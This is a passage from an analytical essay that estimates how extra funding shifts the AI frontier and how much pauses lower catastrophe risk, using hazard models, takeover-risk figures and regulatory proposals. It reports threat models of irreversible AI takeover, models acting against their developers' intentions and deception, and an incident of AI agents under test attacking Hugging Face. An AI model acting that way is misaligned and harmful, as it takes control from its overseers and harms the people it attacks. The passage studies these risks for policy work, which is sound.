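| METR, guessed | Compute only | 0.52–0.88 | 7.2–11.6 |
| *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, fitted to history | Compute only | 0.2 | 2.9 |
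| Cunningham and colleagues' return to research, with METR's guess at rising difficulty | All research inputs | 0.3–1 | 4.3–13.0 |

Most of these values are higher than the 0.25 to 0.5 in the worked example, so the range of 3.6 to 7.0 weeks may be too low for a developer that can get a third more of everything. The range looks more reasonable for a developer that can buy chips but not people, or that pays more for each chip.

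Developers could cheaply estimate ε more precisely. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If managers expected 1.4 times the progress from doubling both, ε would be about 0.5. Randomly varying how much staff and compute teams get would be a better test, but an expensive one.

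### The slow corporation

People have weak intuitions about a change as modest as doubling a budget. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland consider a much larger change by comparing two imaginary companies. NormalCorp, a future frontier developer, works for a year with about 4,000 researchers and 10 million Nvidia H100 chips. SlowCorp has only a week but gets the same total amount of computing, so it runs 50 times as many chips at once. It also has only 800 researchers, none of them better than the median at a leading company.

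Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year, or 5.2 weeks, to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If chips could fully make up for lost time, NormalCorp would need about its whole year. By this estimate, 50 times the chips make SlowCorp at most 5.2 times as fast, which corresponds to an ε of no more than 0.42. The response to chips alone could be stronger, since SlowCorp also has fewer and weaker researchers.

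The thought experiment is mainly meant to compare SlowCorp with a third company, AutomatedCorp, which has 50 years, 200,000 world-class researchers and the same total computing. AutomatedCorp represents a developer with 200,000 AI researchers that each work at 50 times human speed. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects SlowCorp to do badly because it lacks time and people should expect AutomatedCorp to do very well. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

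The comparison could fail if today's developers already have about the right mix of labour and compute. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of growing wheat. Cutting a farm's water a hundredfold greatly reduces the harvest, but increasing it a hundredfold adds little without more land. They doubt that AI research is so finely balanced, because the field's compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since about 2012 and has remained useful throughout. One reader replied that the number of experiments near the frontier limits progress and has not grown in the same way. Another objection is that getting started takes up a larger share of a week than of a year. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that this makes SlowCorp look worse than it should, and suggest giving it two weeks.

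At present, money can buy the extra chips that SlowCorp has but not the extra years that AutomatedCorp has. Greenblatt and Lifland note that a developer effectively can't pay more to get much faster employees. Once AI systems can do the research, chips will supply fast labour as well as run experiments. In METR's model, compute growth comes to affect research output more than labour growth does, partly because automation adds so much labour that can only work in parallel. If so, a dollar spent on chips at that stage will save more time than the historical exponent of 0.2 implies.

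### Checking the estimate against actual leads

Leads between rivals offer a rough check. Transformer says the US has about ten times as much compute as China, because of Nvidia's superior chips and export controls, and that this gives it a lead of about seven months. It doesn't derive either number. Gan reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which is consistent with Transformer's figure.

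If each equal multiplication of compute adds the same amount to a lead, then a third more compute is worth log(4/3)/log(10), or 12.5 per cent, of what ten times the compute is worth. That share of seven months is 3.8 weeks, close to the formula's answer with ε at 0.25. The formula gives a higher figure, 5.4 weeks, with ε at 0.38, the value at which ten times the resources would save a developer seven months out of a year.

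Growth rates provide another estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, alongside the threefold yearly gain in efficiency. Together they multiply the effective size of training runs by 12 to 15 each year. On that trend, a third more training compute puts a developer 5.5 to 6 weeks ahead, and ten times as much puts it ten to eleven months ahead, which is longer than the lead that Transformer reports.

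Copying may explain the shortfall. Chinese developers don't have to discover every method themselves, so their lag is smaller than their shortage of chips alone would make it. Still, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowed methods probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need a new training run to use it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Companies that copy should also need fewer experiments, leaving more of their compute for training. When Epoch AI compared spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax's figures fit this prediction but Z.ai's did not.

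Leads between countries also reflect differences in talent, investment and experience, so crediting all seven months to chips overstates their effect. Copying biases the estimate the other way, because it shortens the lead. The checks are too rough to choose between an ε of 0.25 and one of 0.5, but they make it look unlikely that a third more compute would gain a developer several months.

### From a developer's weeks to frontier weeks

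The calculations so far give the weeks gained by the developer that gets the money. Those weeks all count as frontier weeks only if that developer is already in the lead. If it is four weeks behind and gains seven, it passes the leader and moves the frontier by three weeks.

A developer further behind can even delay the frontier if it takes chips or researchers from the leader. Suppose it outbids the leader for a tenth of the leader's research inputs. With ε at 0.5, the leader then needs 54.8 weeks instead of 52 to reach the milestone. The world gains 2.8 frontier weeks, provided the follower is too far behind to get there first. Chips do move between competitors. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which has its own AI developer, rents out some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. When chips move from a weak developer to the leader, the frontier reaches the milestone sooner, even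 though the industry has no more chips than before.

A follower can also bring the frontier forward by developing methods that the leader copies. If the follower spends $10 billion and its results are worth as much to the leader as $1 billion of the leader's own research, the frontier moves forward by about six days. Methods that spread from the leader to its followers don't move the frontier at first, but they shorten the lead, so the world would gain less if the leader paused.

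Success can also attract further investment, while some new money only replaces other funding. For money that reaches the leader, let d be the share that replaces funding the leader would have had anyway, and let k be the number of further dollars that each new dollar attracts to the leader's research. The formula then uses the net addition, (1 − d + k) × ΔM, instead of ΔM. The table applies this to $10 billion reaching a leader that spends $30 billion a year and is 52 weeks from the milestone.

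| Market response | Net addition | Frontier weeks lost at ε = 0.5 | Frontier weeks lost at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-tenths displaced | $1 billion | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Half displaced | $5 billion | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| None | $10 billion | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Half displaced, and $10 billion attracted | $15 billion | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| $10 billion attracted | $20 billion | 11.7 | 6.2 |

Switching between the invented market responses changes the answer by a factor of about 14 at either elasticity, while halving the elasticity changes it by a factor of about two.

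### Whether markets cancel the effect or amplify it

One view is that markets cancel out most of any single company's effect. If a founder doesn't build a profitable AI product, someone else will see the same opening a few months later. Investors who can't buy shares in one developer buy them in another. A developer that can already raise as much as it knows how to use will respond to an extra billion of revenue by selling fewer shares, and its research will hardly change. And while chip factories run at full capacity, a new buyer gets chips only by outbidding an existing one. On this view, d is close to 1, and a startup moves the frontier forward by days at most.

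The opposite view is that better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, which produces still better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and point out that it can operate within a single company without visibly affecting the wider economy. A success that persuades investors to expect faster progress may therefore raise far more money than it earns. A new product can also show competitors that a market exists, and some of them may then train their own models.

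A second feedback loop runs through research, since better AI systems help build their successors. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this loop with a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If the number is above 1, a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the improvement dies away. Fast progress alone doesn't show that the number is above 1, because growing budgets can also speed up progress.

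Cunningham and colleagues roughly calibrate their model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI capability. AI models gained about 16 points on the index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. In the calibrated model, a one-point gain would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent for progress to keep accelerating without additional staff or compute. They estimate that it actually raises productivity by about 9 per cent, and even that estimate relies on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which they think is very likely too high.

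At 9 per cent, each 1 per cent gain in software efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.59 per cent, then 0.34, and so on, for a total approaching 2.4 per cent. The research loop would then more than double the long-run effect of a lasting increase in research inputs. Much of that effect would come after several development cycles, too late to affect a milestone one year away. The response also seems to be getting stronger as models improve, so the loop may amplify an extra dollar more in two years than it does today.

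How much of a payment's effect the market cancels probably depends on how long it has to respond. Within a few months the number of chips is nearly fixed, so a developer that gets more of them mostly takes them from other developers. Over a year or more, suppliers can build more if buyers are willing to pay. Total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and OpenAI planned to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026. An application startup that pays a developer $200 million a year is too small to change those plans much. A $10 billion investment in the leading developer could change them, especially if it convinced other investors that the next $10 billion would also be profitable.

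## How extra weeks lower the risk

The founder's example assumed that each lost frontier week adds 0.02 percentage points of risk, and Soares's toy model gave about 0.064. A better figure requires estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how quickly safety research makes it less likely. A simpler argument for delay is based on the number of researchers and uses neither estimate.

### Counting researcher-years

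In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* that 40 to 60 per cent of alignment researchers should work on delaying dangerous AI. They believed that about 20 per cent were doing so. This work included building tests that show when a model is dangerous, running experiments that make theoretical worries concrete, and meeting staff at the leading laboratories. One of their reasons was that a year's delay gives everyone in the field another year to work.

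Suppose an average researcher has n years left before dangerous AI arrives. By working directly on alignment, they contribute n researcher-years. If they spend those years delaying AI by d years instead, each of the p researchers in the field gains d years. Delay is the better use of their time when

d × p > n

With 300 researchers and ten years left, one person needs to gain only 10/300 of a year, or about 12 days.

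The figure of 300 comes from Linch, a forum user who commented the next day and used a similar count to argue the opposite. Linch estimated that perhaps 30,000 people were advancing AI capabilities. If one person can slow the field only as much as the average one of them speeds it up, ten years of effort delays AI by 10/30,000 of a year, or about three hours. Someone would have to be about 100 times better at delaying AI than at alignment research for the switch to be worthwhile.

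Larsen and colleagues had a partial answer. They thought a few exceptional people do much of the valuable alignment research, and found it plausible that such people are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median researcher. If three of the 300 researchers are each worth 100 median researchers, the field does the work of 597 median researchers, and a median researcher needs to gain only six days, but most of Linch's gap remains.

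The count also treats all researcher-years as interchangeable. Twelve days for 300 people equals ten years for one person only if the work can be done in parallel. If the work is one of Soares's 25-year chunks of serial research, the delay gives the field only 12 more days on it. Buying time and doing research also overlap. An experiment that reveals a model pursuing the wrong goal may both lead its developer to slow down and help researchers correct the fault.

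Larsen thought the strongest objection was that slowing the leading developers might let a less careful one build AGI first. He and his co-authors guessed the leaders were more than six months ahead of such competitors. They accepted some of this risk because they believed most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment at all.

Even a perfect count would only give a number of researcher-years. A founder or developer also needs to know how much risk those years remove and how much danger there is during the delay.

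### Two kinds of hazard

Gan's model, which supplied one of the earlier values for the elasticity of research speed, includes both. It begins when AI fully automates software engineering, a milestone the AI Futures Project calls Automated Coder, and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Catastrophe in the model means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

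Hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over a period, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of 11 per cent. The probability is below 12 per cent because the catastrophe can happen only once.

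Gan divides the hazard into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from keeping a model of a given capability in use. It adds up month by month, since the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Gan compares the two to mountaineering, where each day at high altitude carries a risk even for someone resting in a tent, and each stretch of the climb carries the risk of a fall.

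Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both parts in the same proportion:

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is the number of units gained per month. Both h and k change as AI becomes more capable. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard from the current model and every later one.

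Slowing down therefore does not lower the risk by itself. A developer that takes twice as long over the same advances faces the same total step hazard and more state hazard. Gan gives an example in which a regulator cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent of a developer's compute, which makes the period a year longer. If safety research achieves nothing in that time, the slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The extra time lowers the risk only if researchers learn enough during it to outweigh the added exposure.

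### The value of a month

During a pause, the developer stops advancing capability, so step hazard disappears while state hazard continues. In Gan's model, a month of pause at a given point in development is worth

v = mA − w

A is the hazard still ahead, meaning all the cumulative hazard between now and the end of the period. A month of safety research reduces that hazard by a proportion m, so learning saves m × A. The exposure while waiting, w, is the state hazard of the current model for one month. (These letters have nothing to do with the M and w in the earlier formula for trading money against weeks.)

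In an invented example, the hazard still ahead is 1, a month of research removes 5 per cent of it, and the current model has a hazard of 0.01 a month. Pausing for a month removes 0.05 of hazard and adds 0.01, so the net reduction, v, is 0.04. If the current model's hazard were above 0.05 a month, pausing would do more harm than good.

The formula is for a short pause. In a longer one, each month of research has less remaining hazard to remove, though the exposure falls as well. For a pause of δ months, the total fall in cumulative hazard is

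v × (1 − e^(−mδ)) / m

With Gan's value of m, a 12-month pause is worth about 7.5 times v. The formula assumes that after the pause the developer follows exactly the same path as it would have without the pause, only later. It also leaves out competitors, so the pause is worth this much only if other frontier developers pause too.

### Where the 8.3 per cent comes from

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. Gan estimates it from judgments in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals for American regulation. In the project's example, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from Automated Coder to the final milestone and carries a 75 per cent risk of an irreversible AI takeover.

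The project then considers a "safety-case" regime. Independent assessors with the same access as a company's employees estimate how much risk the company will create over a given period, and the government limits that risk. The project guesses that this could lower the chance of takeover to around 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, since it would have no new American models and methods to copy.

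Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the period, with 5 per cent of compute going to safety research as usual. A risk of 75 per cent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a risk of 40 per cent to 0.511. The monthly rate of learning, σ, then has to satisfy

0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ)) / σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

The first term is the exposure during the pause, when the newest model has an initial hazard of 0.00235 a month. The second is the later hazard after a year of learning. The solution is σ = 0.0861, so each month of safety research cuts all later hazard by 8.3 per cent, which is the safety yield. A 12-month pause lowers the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493 and adds 0.018 during the wait, for a total of 0.511.

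With that yield, a month of pause at the start is worth

v = 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117

The learning is worth about 50 times the exposure, because the earliest model in the period is not very dangerous by itself and almost all of the hazard is still ahead. This ratio falls later in development.

Gan assumed that a year's delay would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent and calculated the 8.3 per cent yield from that assumption, so the yield is not evidence for it. The AI Futures Project offered the risk figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment. Gan also calls the results "judgments, not estimates". The model is useful for working out what the same guess implies for a pause of a few weeks, or for someone who thinks the danger is smaller.

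Treating the regime as a pause also attributes the effects of its other safety measures to the extra time. The AI Futures Project prefers limits on risk to a simple slowdown partly because they encourage other precautions. A company under such a limit has a reason to choose safer but more expensive designs, monitor its models closely and withdraw any it catches misbehaving. If these measures account for half of the fall in cumulative hazard, the extra 12 months account only for a fall in risk from 75 to 61 per cent, and the yield drops to 3.3 per cent a month.

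The yield could also be too low. The project says its example implies an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. A total risk of 40 per cent means 0.95 per cent per company per month over 18 months, but only 0.57 per cent over the 30 months in Gan's version, so the project may have had a shorter delay in mind. If six extra months were enough to bring the risk down to 40 per cent, the yield would be about 16 per cent a month.

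### From hazard to percentage points

A three-week pause at the start lasts 0.69 months. A small adjustment, needed because the pause lasts longer than an instant, reduces this to 0.67. The pause therefore lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.67 × v, or 0.67 × 0.117 = 0.078, from 1.386 to 1.308. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 73.0 per cent.

Many people think the danger is much lower than 75 per cent. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan reruns the model at lower risks, assuming that the year's pause would still cut hazard in the same proportion, so the yield stays at 8.3 per cent a month while the hazards all shrink.

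At a baseline risk of 10 per cent, the cumulative hazard is 0.1054, about a thirteenth of its value at 75 per cent, and v falls in proportion, from 0.117 to 0.0089. A three-week pause then lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.67 × 0.0089, or 0.0060, to 0.0994. The probability falls from 10 per cent to 9.46 per cent, a drop of about 0.5 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for other baselines.

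| Risk at full speed | Cumulative hazard | Risk removed by a three-week pause at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.3 points |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.5 points |
| 25% | 0.288 | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 0.693 | 2.0 points |
| 75% | 1.386 | 2.0 points |
| 95% | 2.996 | 0.9 points |

Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent and someone who puts it at 75 per cent should value a three-week pause almost equally. The pause lowers the risk by the most percentage points when the baseline risk is about 63 per cent. At lower baselines there is less hazard to remove, and at higher ones so much remains that the catastrophe would probably happen even after a month's research had removed 8 per cent of the hazard. Someone who is nearly certain of disaster should therefore value a three-week pause less than someone who thinks the odds are even, and should want a much longer pause.

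These results come to 0.7 points a week at a baseline of 75 per cent and 0.2 points at 10 per cent, which are 34 and nine times the 0.02 points in the founder's example. But Gan's pause begins at Automated Coder, a milestone the AI Futures Project's staff expect between 2027 and 2030, going by their median forecasts. A startup that speeds up AI today brings the whole period forward without making it shorter. The field then loses a week of research before the milestone, which may be worth more or less than a week after it.

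The value of a pause also depends on how the developer uses the chips it frees. In Gan's model, half of the usual learning needs no extra compute, because a developer learns something just by studying the models its customers use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. If the developer gives all its chips to customers during the pause, it learns at half the usual rate, and three weeks remove 1.0 points from a baseline risk of 75 per cent. If it moves all its capability-research chips into safety research, that research gets 11 times its usual compute but learning is only 2.16 times as fast as usual, and the same three weeks remove 4.5 points.

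Gan's main results assume that what researchers learn from early models protects people from much stronger ones. In Gan's model, a developer that pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its capability-research chips to safety work cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent, a drop of 60 percentage points. If half of the knowledge became useless by the end of the period, the same pause would cut the risk by only 44 points. For example, a method for detecting deception in one model might fail on a successor that reasons differently.

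### Ten years of delay or none

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a second set of guesses, for much longer delays. The four plans, and a fifth called Plan E, differ in how much political will they require.

| Plan | Time gained for safety work | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | Strong international cooperation allows heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled advance |
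| B | 1–3 years | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety work |
| C | 2–9 months | The leading company spends its own lead on safety and hands the work to AI systems quickly, perhaps clumsily |
| D | No set period | A small team inside a company has limited compute for reducing the risk |
| E | None | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E. Dividing the 68-point difference by 120 months gives an average of 0.57 percentage points a month. This average probably understates the value of the first months, because later research has less risk left to remove.

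Gan's method gives a better comparison. Between Plan E and Plan A, cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.073, a factor of 19. If each month removes the same proportion of the remaining hazard, that fall over 120 months requires a yield of 2.4 per cent a month. At that yield, the first three weeks lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, less than a third of Gan's 2.0.

A yield of 8.3 per cent can't continue for ten years if Greenblatt is right about Plan A. In Gan's model, a ten-year pause at the start would leave a risk of about 2.7 per cent, nearly all of it from living with the first model for a decade. Greenblatt's 7 per cent suggests that safety research has diminishing returns, or that some dangers remain however long researchers work. The first months could then be worth much more than the average of 2.4 per cent.

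But the plans differ in much more than time. Plan A includes international cooperation and large investments in safety, while under Plan E hardly anyone is working on safety. If Plan E got ten more years and nothing else changed, almost nobody would use them to reduce the risk, so m in Gan's formula would be close to zero and most of the extra time would only add exposure. Plan D adds a safety team to Plan E but no fixed amount of time, so any reduction in risk from Plan E to Plan D comes mainly from effort.

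It may not be possible to divide the 68 points between time and effort. Ten people working for two years do 20 person-years of research, while one person working for one year does one. Neither the extra people nor the extra time explains the whole difference, because each makes the other more valuable. Governments that agreed to a ten-year delay would probably also have seen clearer warnings and taken more care in other ways. The yield of 2.4 per cent therefore attributes to time a good deal of risk reduction that would come from political will. The AI Futures Project similarly expects a year's breathing room to reduce the risk substantially only if the United States "used it wisely".

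The value of an extra month would be easier to estimate if forecasters judged the risk of the same plan with different amounts of time. For instance, they could say how likely an AI takeover would be if a company with a fixed safety budget had two months, six months or a year before its competitors caught up.

### Other dangers during a delay

Delaying AI also leaves people exposed for longer to other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, that an aligned superintelligence might prevent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares this added risk with the reduction in AI risk from a delay.

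McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He chose a number between 90 per cent, his guess for a world with no alignment research, and the 10 per cent that the philosopher Toby Ord gave for this century on the assumption that people make a serious effort. McAleese then supposes that solving alignment would take about 50 years at a steady pace, so each year of delay removes about one percentage point of AI risk.

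To calculate the risk that delay adds, he uses Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe per century. These are 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change, and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural disasters and natural pandemics. Together they add about 0.003 percentage points a year, so a year's delay removes around 300 times as much risk as it adds.

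New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord's estimates are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers from human activity and 1 in 50 for other such risks. Together they come to about 8 per cent this century, close to his figure for AI. If superintelligence came first and was aligned, it could help people through the arrival of these technologies. If it came last, people would have to survive the others without its help and then face AI as well. McAleese therefore thinks that accelerating AI could lower the total risk if the other technologies were more dangerous than AI, or were becoming so. He doesn't think this makes a one-year delay unwise, but he would not extend the delay to hundreds of years.

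Over a few weeks, the other dangers add little risk. Spread evenly over the century, the 8 per cent comes to 0.08 points a year, or about 0.005 points in three weeks. A three-week pause in Gan's model removes about 100 times as much at a baseline AI risk of 10 per cent. The danger from new technologies may not be spread evenly, though. If the whole 8 per cent fell within the next ten years, three weeks would add about 0.05 points, still only a tenth of what Gan's pause removes. But that would nearly cancel the 0.06-point reduction that McAleese estimates for a three-week delay.

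The three guesses about the value of delay are far apart.

| Source | Delay | Assumed fall in risk | Yield per month | Risk removed by the first three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, from the AI Futures Project's judgments | 1 year | 75% to 40% | 8.3% | 2.0 points |
| Greenblatt, with the whole difference credited to time | 10 years | 75% to 7% | 2.4% | 0.6 points |
| McAleese | 1 year | 50% to 49% | 0.2% | 0.06 points |

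Much of the 35-fold gap between Gan's and McAleese's estimates probably comes from the periods they considered. McAleese considered ordinary years of research by a small field, whereas Gan's months come after AI has automated software engineering and can do much of the research itself. Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that a year of research with AI assistants would be worth five to ten times as much as a year of research in 2022. That would raise McAleese's estimate for three weeks to between 0.3 and 0.6 points, about the same as the figure from Greenblatt's plans.

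A delay may also change the conditions in which people build dangerous AI. McAleese warns that a war, or just worse relations between the major powers, would make it harder for countries to cooperate and might push them into a race. He also worries about a hardware overhang, in which chips become so plentiful and cheap during a delay that many more organisations can build a superintelligence, including some too small to afford a safety team. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if countries leave large amounts of compute unused under an international agreement and the agreement then collapses, development could be extremely fast.

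Compute growth during a pause can also lower the risk. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points even if safety research achieved nothing. The developer's compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later moves through the most dangerous stages faster and spends less time with each model. Gan assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, the developer could lose that benefit when it catches up. Both effects are small for a short pause, since compute that doubles every six months grows by only about 8 per cent in three weeks.

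## When in development a week is worth most

The three-week pauses in Gan's model all came right after Automated Coder, the point when AI fully automates software engineering. A pause of the same length would be worth a different amount at another time. A year later, researchers would have stronger AI systems to help them, but they would also be working with a more dangerous model, and less of the total hazard would remain.

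### Saving time for the end

Better AI gives safety researchers more realistic systems to study and more capable assistants, so a developer that can slow down only so much before a competitor overtakes it might do better to save the delay for later. Grace (2022) raises this argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought it plausible but possibly wrong, and knew of no analysis that settled it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses similar reasoning to argue for moving fast and then pausing briefly.

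People also respond to danger they can see. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on developers to slow down. The attack was one of two developments that had changed his mind, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. The weaker systems of 2022 could hardly have shown people this danger.

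The AI Futures Project raises a related objection to regulation that would limit capability research to a small, constant share of each developer's compute. It argues that most of the extra time would come while models were still fairly weak. It would rather have that time late in development, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

By the equations in Gan's scenario, cutting capability research to 7.7 per cent of compute adds 12 months to the usual 18, but 11.1 of the extra months come in the lower half of the capability range. Only 0.9 come in the upper half, which contains three-quarters of the danger. Because compute doubles every six months, the slowed developer reaches the upper half with 3.6 times the compute it would otherwise have had, which offsets much of the cut.

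Two of the project's other proposals gain time later in development. One caps the risk that a company may create each month. The other lets developers use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to help with AI research, which slows them most when models are improving fastest. Gan compares these rules with the constant limit, adjusting each so that it delays no stage of development by more than a year. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the probability of catastrophe, which starts at 75 per cent.

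| Rule | When most of the extra time comes | Safety yield stays constant | Yield triples as capability rises | Safety research improves with total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant compute shares | Early | 58.6 | 63.2 | 70.9 |
| Cap on monthly risk | Late | 10.5 | 65.0 | 73.7 |
| Older models for research | Late | 6.8 | 18.9 | 36.0 |

With a constant yield, the constant limit does far better even though its extra time comes early. Part of its advantage comes from Gan's version also raising safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of compute. That increase alone, without any delay, would lower the risk by 29.1 points, about half of the total. The cap on risk does slightly better than the constant limit only if safety research becomes much more productive during development. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the cap raises the risk by 24.5 points, because the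 developer spends many months with a dangerous model and learns little.

### Waiting beside a dangerous model

A safety method discovered at the start removes more hazard than one discovered near the end, because it protects people from every later model. Waiting also becomes more dangerous as development proceeds. In Gan's scenario, a developer that pauses but keeps its newest model in use faces a hazard of about 0.002 a month at the start of the period and about 0.6 at the end. Pausing for a month at the end would carry a 44 per cent chance of catastrophe during the pause.

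When the usual 5 per cent of compute goes to safety research, the value of a month, measured as net hazard removed, starts at 0.117 and falls below zero at month 15.9. The table shows the values Gan's equations give for the months in between and for other uses of the developer's chips.

| Month in which the pause begins | Usual safety research | Capability-research chips moved to safety | All chips serve customers |
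|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 0.255 | 0.057 |
| 12 | 0.088 | 0.211 | 0.035 |
| 15 | 0.039 | 0.143 | −0.006 |
| 17 | −0.126 | −0.060 | −0.154 |

At a baseline risk of 75 per cent, a change of 0.01 in hazard changes the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. With the usual safety research, a month's pause at month 12 lowers the risk by about 2.2 points, but one at month 17 raises it by almost three.

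Much of the decline comes from the assumption that the dangerous model stays in use. If the developer withdrew the model during the pause, and this removed all the hazard of waiting, a month's pause at month 15 would be worth 0.090, compared with 0.119 at the start. The early pause would then be worth a third more than the later one, instead of three times as much.

A late week can be worth more than an early one if safety research becomes productive enough. For an ordinary short pause to be worth as much as one at the start, research would have to be 1.3 times as productive by month 12, 1.9 times by month 15 and 5.3 times by month 17. Gan tests a case in which productivity triples over the whole period. Because capability grows slowly for the first year, productivity is up only 38 per cent at month 12, which makes a pause of a few weeks slightly more valuable then than at the start. By month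 15 it is up 72 per cent, less than the 90 per cent needed.

Gan finds that a 12-month pause with the freed chips moved to safety research works best if it starts immediately, even if the research yield triples. A pause that long already removes nearly 90% of the later hazard, so better research adds little, while starting late leaves the earlier hazard in place.

The best date moves only if early knowledge also goes out of date. If half of it becomes useless over the period and the yield stays constant, the best start is month 2.1, but waiting until then gains only 0.03 points. If the yield also triples, the best start moves to month 9.2, and the pause lowers the risk by 47.9 points instead of 44.8. These dates depend on how long development takes. If the period lasts 36 months, the best start in the last case is month 26.1, and waiting until then gains 6.2 points.

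A cap on monthly hazard can require an even later start. In the 18-month version of that last case, with a cap of 0.15 a month, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the hazard within the cap. An earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge to protect people from the final models, and a later one begins after the developer has exceeded the cap.

### What the chips do in the meantime

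For most of the period, how the chips are used matters more than when the delay happens. A month of delay at month 15 with the freed chips working on safety is worth more than an ordinary month at the start, and 2.5 times as much as a month at the start with every chip serving customers. When Gan compares 12-month pauses that each start at their best date, the pause that moves chips to safety research lowers the risk by 54.8 points, compared with 12.3 for the one that gives them all to customers.

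Yet the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is the second kind of pause, because it is easier to enforce. An auditor only has to check that no chips are being used for research. Telling safety research from capability research is much harder, since a lot of work is both.

To get round this, the project suggests reserving some compute for safety research and requiring developers to publish the code and results from it. A company that used the reserved chips to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of the published work, making it less useful. The project would start with about 5 per cent of compute and raise the share to perhaps 25 per cent if the results were good.

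### Losing a year now to gain time later

One defence of a startup that speeds up AI today is that some of the lost time comes back later, when it is worth more. Losing a year now and regaining half a year later breaks even if later time is worth twice as much. If only three months come back, later time has to be worth four times as much.

Time later in development might well be valuable enough to justify losing some earlier. If it is worth five times as much as earlier time, the low end of Larsen and colleagues' range for research with AI assistants, the trade is worthwhile as long as more than a fifth of the lost time is recovered later.

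Grace describes how time lost by pushing ahead now could be regained later. If the money available for hardware grows by a certain amount each year, developers who speed up now may have to slow down later while they wait for more chips. The date of powerful AI might hardly change, and researchers would have longer to study advanced systems before they became catastrophic.

Gan's equations allow a rough test. Suppose better methods bring Automated Coder forward by a year, but nobody builds data centres any faster. The developer then enters the period after Automated Coder with a quarter of the compute it would have had, works half as fast at first, and takes 26.6 months to finish instead of 18. The world loses 12 months before Automated Coder and gains 8.6 after it, so the gain equals the loss if the later months are worth 1.4 times as much as the earlier ones. Only about three weeks of the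 8.6 months fall in the upper half of the capability range.

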